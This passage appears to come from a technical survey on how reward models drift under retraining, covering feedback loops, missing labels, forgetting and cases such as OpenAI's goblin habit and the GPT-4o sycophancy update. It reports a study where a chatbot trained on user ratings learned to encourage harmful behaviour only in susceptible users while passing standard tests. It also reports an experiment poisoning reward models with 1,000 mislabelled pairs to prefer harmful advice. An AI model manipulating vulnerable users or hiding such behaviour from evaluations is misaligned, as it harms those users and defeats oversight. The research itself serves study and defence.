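Lowering $g$ from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts each group's effective pairs by two-thirds. A group that supplies 50 pairs a round drops from 450 effective pairs to 150, while one that supplies 950 drops from 8,550 to 2,850. The loss does more harm to the smaller group, which has far fewer pairs to begin with.

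To see the trade-off, suppose the reward model can tell the two groups' pairs apart, perhaps by topic or dialect, and estimates how often each group prefers a certain style. Both groups' true rates start near 50% and move by half a point per round. The average weighted label is $g/(1-g)$ rounds old, so the estimate lags by 2 points at $g=0.8$ and by half a point at $g=0.5$. Combining this lag with sampling noise gives the typical error:

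| Group | Typical error at g = 0.8 | Typical error at g = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950 pairs per round | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 50 pairs per round | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |

Forgetting faster halves the error for the large group and raises it by a third for the small one. A developer who tunes $g$ to maximize average accuracy would choose the faster setting. The best setting also depends on how quickly each group's preferences change, so a single value can suit one group and harm another even if the groups are the same size.

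Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, tested the extreme case, in which old data disappear completely. They trained a reward model on summaries of posts about relationships, then continued training it on other topics without the original pairs. Its accuracy on relationship posts fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. When they used a method that discourages changes to weights important for the first task, accuracy fell only to 72.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new topics. Accuracy could fall similarly for a group of people whose labels stop arriving, though the experiment tested topics rather than groups.

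*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from a few examples in its input instead of being retrained. The model also uses how long people took to choose, because choices alone do not always reveal their preferences. A developer could supply separate examples for each group instead of pooling them, but would still need up-to-date choices from the groups that supply the fewest.

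## How a reward model influences the data it is next trained on

A reward model causes some of the changes in the policy, the annotators and their preferences that it must then adapt to. Its scores shape what the policy writes, which affects the responses people see, get used to and label. Users who are badly served may also leave and stop providing labels. Each of these effects can create a feedback loop in which the reward model's mistakes change the data that should correct them.

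Most theory about such feedback loops concerns loans, rankings and image generators, so applying it to gaps between groups in a reward model is an inference.

### When repeated retraining settles

Some predictions change the thing they predict. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app. If the app predicts that a side road will be fastest, enough drivers may take it to make the prediction wrong. A prediction can also help make itself true. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

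Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that people produce after a developer deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining on those data gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily the best choice, because a different model might have a lower loss on the data it would produce. It isn't necessarily fair either, since the loss is an average over everyone.

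A theorem from 2020 by Perdomo and others gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model:

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature of at least $c$, so every data set has exactly one best model.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most $\kappa$ times the change in the data.
- Small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. The distance between $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$ is at most $\epsilon$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta'$.

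Write $G(\theta)$ for the model that results from retraining after $\theta$. Then, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the theorem,

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\epsilon\kappa}{c}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\epsilon\kappa/c$ is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting model. At 0.5, for example, each round at least halves the distance between any two starting models. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining can diverge, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026).

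Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated RLHF fits this framework. The reward model is the predictor, and policy training uses its scores to produce a policy that generates new responses. They argue that policy training generally breaks the condition on small changes, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

If the reference policy writes two responses equally often, the best policy writes the first with probability $\sigma(m/\beta)$, where $m$ is the margin. Suppose retraining moves the margin from −0.005 to 0.005. With $\beta=0.1$, the first response's share rises from 49% to 51%. With $\beta=0.0001$, the value in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, it rises from almost 0 to almost 100%. Real training stops short of the optimum, which makes the change smaller, but $\epsilon$ could still be far too large for the theorem to apply. The theorem also requires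 a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have.

Retraining may still settle when the theorem doesn't guarantee it, as the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran suggest, but a developer has to check whether it does.

Farina and Perdomo offer a weaker guarantee that holds however strongly the model affects the data, as long as the loss is convex. For each deployment, the developer picks a model at random from a suitable mixture. No single model would then have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Their algorithm finds such a mixture with few deployments. However, this guarantee is also about average loss, so a small group could do badly under every model in the mixture.

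### How feedback can open a gap between equal groups

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) examines where retraining leads when a model strongly influences the data it is retrained on. The example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction itself, because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently.

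For one kind of input, let $s$ be the stable signal, which is the part of the average outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Let $b$ be the feedback strength, which is how much the outcome rises when the current prediction $f_t$ rises by 1. The average outcome is then $s+bf_t$. Retraining chooses the new prediction $a$ that minimises

$$\big(a-(s+bf_t)\big)^2+d\,a^2,$$

where $d$ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

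$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+b f_t}{1+d},\qquad f_\infty=\frac{s}{1+d-b}.$$

The distance from the fixed point $f_\infty$ is multiplied by $b/(1+d)$ each round, so predictions settle there if $b$ is between $-(1+d)$ and $1+d$.

Hardt lets $b$ differ between inputs, so we can work out what could happen to two groups. Suppose a reward model predicts how highly each group will rate a certain style of response. Both groups like the style equally, so $s=1$ for each, and both predictions start at 1. But group A uses the chatbot more and gets used to the style faster, so $b$ is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

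| Round | A, d = 0 | B, d = 0 | Gap | A, d = 1 | B, d = 1 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Settled | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Without regularisation, a gap opens between groups that began with the same tastes and predictions. An accuracy test would not reveal a problem, because the predictions match the actual ratings, which have risen to 2 for group A and 1.25 for group B. Regularisation keeps the gap much smaller, with ratings settling at 1.33 for A and 1.11 for B, but the predictions are only half of those ratings.

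This illustration is inferred from a simplified squared-loss model with unlimited data, and its feedback strengths are invented. But Hardt shows that the same update applies to logistic loss without regularisation, provided the log-odds of a choice equal $s+bf_t$. This suggests a version for preference pairs in which the margin replaces the rating. In the same example, 73% of each group would prefer the style at first, rising to 88% of group A and 78% of group B once the loop settled.

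Feedback can also shrink a gap. If both groups have the same $s$ and a $b$ of 0.5, but the first reward model wrongly gives them different scores, the difference halves every round. If $s$ differs, say 1 for A and 0.8 for B, the same feedback doubles the gap from 0.2 to 0.4. With a $b$ of −0.5 for both groups, perhaps because people tire of whatever they see most, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.13. If $b$ is 1 or more for only one group, that group's predictions grow without limit unless the developer adds enough regularisation.

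A developer could in principle estimate $b$ for each group from three successive versions of the model. In the unregularised example, group A's prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25, and the ratio of the second change to the first is $b$. This method fails if preferences also drift for other reasons, because the changes then include that drift too.

Hardt also has a more optimistic result for cases where only the ranking matters. If the developer rescales all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, the ranking converges to that of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback is. For example, if clicks depend 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, the ranking converges to one based on quality alone, though a bound on the remaining error halves only about every seven rounds.

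However, this proof holds only if feedback is equally strong for every input. Suppose style X has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.2, while style Y has a signal of 0.8 and feedback of 0.5. Without regularisation, their scores settle at 1.25 and 1.6, so the style with the weaker signal ranks first. If group B prefers X and uses the chatbot less than the other group, its preferred style could lose the top rank this way.

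Hardt's formula also assumes that the labels contain some signal from outside the loop, that every kind of input keeps getting labels, and that the model is flexible enough to fit each kind separately. All three assumptions can fail for a reward model.

### Training only on what users choose

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that may have no outside signal. A generator produces several candidates, users pick the one they like best, and the next generator trains on the chosen outputs. The users' tastes also move towards what the generator produces. The loop has no separate reward model, but users' choices play a similar role.

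Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of output $x$ in round $t$, $r_t(x)$ its current appeal to users and $\tau$ how sharply they choose. If users see a very large number of candidates, then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\eta\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_t}\big[e^{\tau r_t(z)}\big]}.$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed set of real reference data, and $\eta$ is the share of training data that comes from users' choices. When $\eta=1$, this is the formula for the best RLHF policy, with the previous generator as the reference policy and $\beta=1/\tau$. Small advantages therefore compound over rounds of retraining. With $\tau=5$, an advantage of 0.2 in appeal multiplies an output's odds against a less appealing one by 2.7 in one round and by about 150 in five.

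Without reference data, each output has an equilibrium in which the generator produces only that output and users' tastes match it. Which equilibrium the system reaches depends on where it starts. Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a large enough early advantage becomes the only one the generator produces. They also prove that enough reference data leads to a single equilibrium, regardless of the starting point.

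One experiment used image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When users initially favoured aeroplanes and the generator trained only on their choices, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially favoured cats, the generator's output shifted towards cats. When reference data made up 90% of the training data, the ten classes kept nearly equal shares whichever class users initially favoured.

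The proofs cover much narrower conditions than these experiments. The lock-in theorem applies only if one output makes up more than three-quarters of production, whereas aeroplanes started at a tenth. For the users in the experiment, the theorem on reference data would apply only if chosen images made up less than one in a billion training images. Wei and colleagues describe its constants as worst-case values, and the experiments suggest that far less reference data can be enough.

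The experiments also provide little evidence about changing preferences. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output each round, so the original preference still carried about 82% of the weight after 20 rounds. A nearly fixed preference for aeroplanes, applied repeatedly, would explain most of the result. Wei and colleagues cite other work with stronger evidence that AI outputs can change people's views, in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions.

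The team also looked for the cheapest way to keep four image classes at 8% of output or more. They assumed that pictures of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as the cheapest pictures.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Protected classes at 8% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers from every class | 50% | 41,000 | 0 of 4 |
| Equal numbers from every class | 80% | 65,600 | 4 of 4 |
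| Chosen by the team's method | 33% | 44,043 | 4 of 4 |

Targeting the rare classes cost a third less than collecting enough examples of every class. The same may be true of collecting new labels from small groups of people. But the model has a single preference shared by all users, so it can't represent how the tastes of two groups would develop side by side.

Wei and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Hardt, mainly because all the data in their user-only loop depend on the generator and its users. Adding reference data provides something like a stable signal. New human labels provide such a signal for a reward model only to the extent that the policy's earlier responses haven't shaped the labellers' tastes.

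### Labels that never arrive

A model can also go wrong by preventing the collection of labels it needs. Valdrighi and colleagues study lenders, who learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. In their small example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants have the feature value −1, and the rest have the value 1. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum. It predicts repayment with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ for applicants with the value 1 and $\sigma(-\theta)$ for the others, so raising the prediction for one group lowers it for the other.

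If every applicant had a label, the best $\theta$ would be 0. Suppose instead that the lender starts with any $\theta$ above 0 and approves only applicants with non-negative scores. It then lends only to those with the value 1. They all repay, so retraining moves $\theta$ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives them a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else 0.7%. The lender wrongly refuses 90% of applicants, yet the model is almost perfect on the labelled cases. This happens even though the applicants don't react to the model.

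A reward model has a milder version of the same problem, because people usually label only responses the policy generates. Suppose two styles are equally good, the reference policy uses them equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 too low. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy uses the underrated style in only 0.7% of its responses. Out of 1,000 random pairs of responses, about 13 would then compare the two styles, down from 500 before policy training.

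Overrated responses, like the flattering ones in the earlier example, become common and so receive the labels that correct their scores. Retraining is therefore likely to correct scores that are too high better than scores that are too low. This matters for groups whose preferred style starts with a low score. Mire and colleagues found low scores for replies in African American Language. If some of those scores are mistakes, a policy trained on them would rarely write the replies that could reveal the mistakes.

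Pooling the pairs from every round helps because the early pairs still contain the underrated style. For cases without labels, Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for each case's chance of a positive label and minimising the worst-case loss over those ranges. The distance between the resulting model and the one that full labels would give is bounded, and the bound shrinks as more cases get labels or the ranges narrow. In a lending simulation, this method came close to retraining with every label. A simpler option for a reward model's developer is to have an older policy write some responses in the neglected style and pay people to compare them.

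### Labels the model writes itself

Some developers fill in missing labels with the model's own predictions. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) analyses this practice for decisions such as college admissions. Applicants improve their applications just enough for the latest model to accept them. The model labels them as qualified, and these labels go into the next training set along with a few human labels.

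Because the training set fills up with positive labels, each new model accepts a larger share of applicants than the last. When human labels are scarce enough, the model eventually accepts everyone, even though the share of applicants who are qualified may fall. In simulations with one human label for every 20 from the model, acceptance rates rose towards 100%.

A more careful method stops the drift by drawing each label at random according to the model's predicted probability. If the model gives applicants a 60% chance of being qualified, it labels them as qualified 60% of the time.

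Xie and Zhang then consider two groups that are identical, except that human labellers underrate one of them. They measure unfairness as the difference in acceptance rates and prove what happens under each method:

| How the model labels applicants | Effect on the underrated group |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed labels for both groups | It stays behind until the model accepts everyone |
| Random labels for both groups | It stays equally far behind |
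| Fixed labels for the underrated group, random labels for the other | It catches up, then overtakes the other group |

The gap closes in the first case only because the model no longer distinguishes between applicants, so a shrinking gap can be a bad sign. In one simulation of the last case, the gap was smallest after five rounds, which suggests that a developer could stop when the gap is smallest.

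A second theorem concerns groups that may differ from each other. It shows that enforcing equal acceptance rates in every round can keep a disadvantaged group behind, as judged by the rates it would have without the rule, if applicants know the acceptance threshold accurately enough. Without the rule, the group overtakes the other under some conditions, but the theorem doesn't establish how common those conditions are.

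The closest parallel in RLHF is self-labelling, which R2M and SAVE use. Preference pairs prevent the most extreme outcome because one response in each pair must be ranked lower. Methods that label single responses as good or bad lack this safeguard.

Hardt's analysis of language models trained on their own text suggests how much human labels might help. Suppose people label 10% of new pairs, and the reward model labels the rest at random according to its own predicted probabilities. If each round uses only new pairs, about 12% of the original error is left after 20 rounds. If the developer instead pools new pairs with all the old ones, and the original data set was as large as one round's additions, about 77% is left. Pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but the judge supplied all their labels. When most labels come from the reward model, pooling also preserves that model's old mistakes.

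### A reward model too simple to correct itself

Honest labels for every kind of response may not be enough to correct a reward model that can't represent what people want. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining such a model can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. They attribute this to short-sighted policy training, which treats the reward model as fixed even though the policy's responses determine how it will change.

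They work out what a policy would maximise if it took the next retraining into account. The answer is the current score plus a term for how training on the response would change the policy's future scores. In a simplified version with squared loss, the extra term for a response is

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the response's true value, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and the gradient measures how easily training changes the score. If the reward model overrates a response, the term is negative, because an honest label would bring the score down. If it underrates the response, the term is positive, so the policy has a reason to write it and collect the missing evidence.

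Developers don't know $U$, so the team also tested a substitute based on how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update. For example, if training has just lowered the scores of one kind of response, the method treats those scores as still too high.

In the main language experiment, a policy with 1 billion parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt and trained on the one with the best score. Another language model then compared the policies on 817 questions. When the method had access to the simulated judge's true preferences, the policy trained with the extra term won 63% of decided comparisons against the standard policy. With the substitute, it won 55%, and nearly half of all comparisons were ties. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so repeating the training could easily change the 55% result.

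It is also unclear how much the problem affects large reward models. Gauthier and colleagues found in smaller experiments that collapse was more likely when the reward model was too simple, and that a larger one could make standard training work much better. In the language experiment, they trained only the reward model's final layer, which limited what it could learn.

### A habit that spread between users

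OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a loop in a deployed chatbot. It explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced much of this behavior to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful.

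The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the audited data sets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for responses with these words. Since the responses answered the same tasks, per-prompt constants in the reward can't explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was.

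The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the words more common, some of the model's responses became examples for later training, and the next model used the words even more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and a surprising number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

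Removing the original cause did not end the habit immediately. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

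This is good evidence that a reward meant for one set of users can affect everyone else. The comparison with and without the Nerdy instructions supports the explanation, although OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward to confirm it. The case doesn't show harm to a demographic group, since the users had chosen a personality and the result was mostly a nuisance. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on human preferences. But a reward model that favours one group's style could spread that style in the same way, and the change would be harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

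### Behaviour aimed at a few users

An older experiment found that a model can also limit a behaviour to the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users and was then trained directly on their ratings, without a separate reward model.

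In one scenario, simulated users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rated responses more sensibly. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. An average over all users would barely show this problem, because the model could fail every susceptible user and still behave well in 98% of conversations.

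The simulation made susceptible users easier to recognise than they would be in real life. A language model wrote each user's background and had instructions to hint that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users give weaker clues, but they have longer conversations in which to reveal them.

Feedback from other users probably explains the contrast with the goblins. In the simulation, users who were not susceptible rated harmful encouragement badly, so training rewarded the model for telling the two kinds of user apart. The Nerdy reward did not apply to other conversations, so it did not penalize goblins there. If so, a habit that looks harmless is more likely to spread than one that most users dislike, while a habit that harms only a few users can remain hidden among them.

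The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes scored better. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test results but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model worked somewhat better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

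## What one narrow update can change

The feedback loops above build up over many rounds, but a single small update can also change a reward model in ways its developer did not intend. Suppose a company wants friendlier medical answers and trains its reward model on 1,000 new pairs about politeness in medical advice. The model's scores for financial and legal advice may also change, even though none of the pairs mentions money or law.

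### How a small batch affects other preferences

A scalar reward model scores every topic with the same parameters. Take two preference pairs, A and B, with margins $m_A$ and $m_B$. One training step on pair A changes the margin of pair B by approximately

$$\Delta m_B\approx\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m_A)\big)\,\nabla m_A\cdot\nabla m_B,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient $\nabla m$ lists how strongly a margin responds to each parameter. If the parameter changes that widen A's margin also widen B's, the product of the gradients is positive and B benefits. If they narrow B's margin, B loses. This can happen even if the two pairs have no words in common.

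Old pairs normally limit the damage if they stay in the training data. If training on A lowers B's margin, B's loss rises and its gradient grows, which pushes the margin back up. When a developer trains only on the new batch, B contributes no gradient and this correction is lost. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that every round of updates after pretraining risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

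An update can also change the balance between reward signals. Suppose a developer adds the scores from a general reward model and a model of user ratings. The general model scores an honest answer 1.5 points higher than a flattering one, and the ratings model scores the flattering answer 1 point higher, so the honest answer's total is higher by 0.5 points. If an update halves the gap between the general model's scores, the flattering answer's total is higher by 0.25 points, even though each model still ranks the two answers as it did before.

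### A thousand pairs of harmful advice

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reward models. Puri and Prakash started with two strong open 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. Each training example paired a sound answer to a question with a plausible but harmful answer of similar length. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer is to see a medical professional that day, while the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

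Puri and Prakash trained each reward model for one pass over 1,000 pairs of answers, either all medical or all financial, in which they had deliberately labelled the harmful answer as the preferred one. They then tested it on 799 new pairs from eight domains. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the reward models could not succeed just by recognising the writing style of the training data.

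Before this training, both models preferred the sound answer in every test pair. After training on medical pairs, the Llama-based model preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of pairs outside medicine. After training on financial pairs, it did so in 97.3% of pairs outside finance. Medical training reversed the preference in every home-safety pair but in only 55% of pairs about relationships.

The model's preference for harmful advice was hard to see in its scores on a general benchmark, RewardBench 2, which is a newer version of RewardBench. Its overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, but both were still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. The safety score fell further, by 11.0 points after medical training and 6.6 after financial training, but even those drops would not lead a reader to expect a model that prefers harmful advice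 most of the time.

The models had not learned to prefer harm in general, though. On pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the user should do when bored, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of cases after medical training and 37% after financial training.

Because the labels were chosen deliberately, this is closer to sabotage than to an ordinary retraining mistake. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, both models come from one developer, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the altered models. They also did not test demographic preferences, so applying their results to gaps between groups is an inference.

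### Politeness training caused errors too

The control experiment is more relevant to ordinary retraining, because its labels were harmless. Puri and Prakash trained the same models on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as preferred. The table shows how the Llama-based model then ranked the 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice. A negative margin means harmful advice scored higher on average.

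| Training | Average margin for sound advice | Harmful advice scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 37.06 | 0% |
| Politeness, small adapter | 2.98 | 9.5% |
| Politeness, all weights | 1.41 | 19.4% |
| Harmful medical advice, small adapter | −2.63 | 87.6% |
| Harmful financial advice, small adapter | −3.56 | 97.6% |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. Training an adapter for politeness led to errors in 22% of medical pairs and in 2 to 13% of pairs in each of the other domains.

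Shrinking every margin by the same factor would cause no errors, because the rankings would stay the same. Here the average margin shrank 12-fold but the spread only 6-fold, so the average fell from 2.8 standard deviations above zero to 1.3. If the margins follow a bell curve, about 9% of them should then be below zero, close to the 9.5% observed.

Even without ranking errors, the smaller margins could affect a policy. If the policy trains on this reward model alone, dividing all the margins by 12 has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty 12 times stronger. If a developer adds the score to another signal at a fixed weight, the other signal gains influence. Rescaling the scores after each update would correct both problems but not the 9.5% of rankings that are wrong.

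The control varied more than politeness. The politer answers were also 29% longer, contained 37% more hedging words and tended to leave out specific causes. After training, the model's margins correlated more strongly with hedging (0.26, up from 0.07), and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedging than the sound ones, which may explain some of the errors. Real batches of feedback are likely to have similar side effects, because annotators who choose the politer answer also choose its other traits.

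The reward model initially preferred sound advice by a very large margin. A reward model's margin between two styles that matter to a small group may be much smaller, so a smaller disturbance could reverse that ranking. Puri and Prakash's results make this plausible, but testing it would require scoring preference pairs from that group before and after an update.

### Why the margins shrank

These reward models convert a prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$, at the last token of the text. The score is the product of $h$ with a fixed-length list of weights, $w$:

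$$r=w\cdot h=\|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two. In the Llama-based model, the lengths hardly changed during training, at about 0.99 for $w$ and 145 for $h$. The direction of $w$ hardly changed either, so nearly all the change in scores came from the direction of $h$.

At first, the average angle to $w$ was 77.9° for sound advice and 92.8° for harmful advice. These angles give scores of about 30 and −7, which accounts for the margin of 37. Politeness training reduced the difference between the angles from 14.9° to 1.2°. Near 90°, one degree changes the score by about 2.5 points, so the margin fell to about 3. Training on harmful advice also brought the angles together, but then reversed their order, leaving harmful advice 1.0 to 1.4° closer to $w$ than sound advice.

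After 10 of the 63 training steps on harmful advice, or about 160 pairs, the difference between the angles had shrunk by about 70%, but the model still scored sound advice higher in at least 92% of pairs. The remaining steps reversed that ranking.

This explains how the scores changed, but not why narrow training reduces the angles. The angles also may not have to shrink for preferences to reverse. When Puri and Prakash trained the underlying Llama language model directly on the same preference pairs, its preference reversed even though its internal representations of sound and harmful answers moved further apart.

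That comparison also suggests that reward models may be easier to disturb than language models. Direct training on the harmful pairs raised the Llama language model's preference for harmful answers from 25% to 67–71%, and the Qwen language model's from 22.5% to about 30%. The reward models built on them reached 88–98%. The two kinds of model need different measures of preference, so these percentages are not exactly comparable.

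### When improving one preference worsens another

Other experiments use realistic labels but train policies directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards one goal and then towards a second. They measured the share of response pairs in which the trained model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

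| First goal, then second goal | First goal after stage 1 | First goal after stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Following instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |

Training on one goal often changed the figure for the other before the second stage began. Training on helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness figure to 41.1%. Training on following instructions alone raised the honesty figure to 84.3%, probably because the two sets of labels reward many of the same qualities. A narrow update can therefore help or harm a preference its labels don't cover.

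An average margin can move in the opposite direction from accuracy. With a different set of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, training on harmlessness raised the average margin for helpfulness from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second goal directly opposed the first. They compared the directions in which the two goals pushed the parameters, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), and found average values between −0.007 and 0.028. They suggest that gradual drift or the absence of old data is a better explanation than direct conflict. The evidence is limited because they took only five to eight measurements per run and noise pulls the values towards zero.

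The closest evidence on demographic groups comes from *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* by Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026). They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to avoid gender bias, using 3,847 questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. One question describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is a good teacher. If the text gives no relevant evidence, the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

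After training, overall accuracy improved for most of the nine attributes in the test. But on questions without enough evidence, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models. It also fell for sexual orientation and disability. Half of the training questions did contain enough evidence to choose a person, so training may have made the models more likely to name someone. That would improve accuracy on questions with enough evidence and reduce it on the others.

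The BBQ results show that training a model to reduce one bias can make others worse while the average improves. They do not measure agreement with the members of each group, because BBQ's designers wrote the correct answers.

The problem also occurs outside preference training. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce one bias at a time in ten language models by changing their prompts, internal activations or weights, but other biases often became worse. They attribute this to overlapping internal representations of different groups, which would also affect a reward model built on the same kind of network.

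### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of a changed balance between reward signals is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

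OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, weighted by importance. The update combined changes to how OpenAI incorporated user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

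OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report training the model without the new signal, so the contribution of each change is unknown. It also doesn't say whether the signals came from learned reward models. Still, the explanation is consistent with how scores combine, because a reward model can lose its influence on the combined score even if its own rankings stay the same.

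The usual checks did not stop the release. Results on fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable results. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

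OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. Its account doesn't break down the effects by group, so it is unclear whether the update harmed some users more than others. Uneven harm seems likely, since OpenAI says many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where agreement can do more harm than in a request for a recipe. Average ratings could hide such harm, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

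### Replaying old data and limiting changes

Pooling the data from every round, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, is the most direct protection against forgetting. Cheaper methods keep only a sample of old examples and mix it with the new ones, which is known as replay. Other methods limit how far the new training can move the model. A weight penalty, for example, minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i\Omega_i\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\mathrm{old}}\big)^2,$$

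where $\Omega_i$ estimates how important parameter $i$ was for the earlier tasks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An output penalty instead discourages changes in the model's outputs on old examples and leaves the weights free to move.

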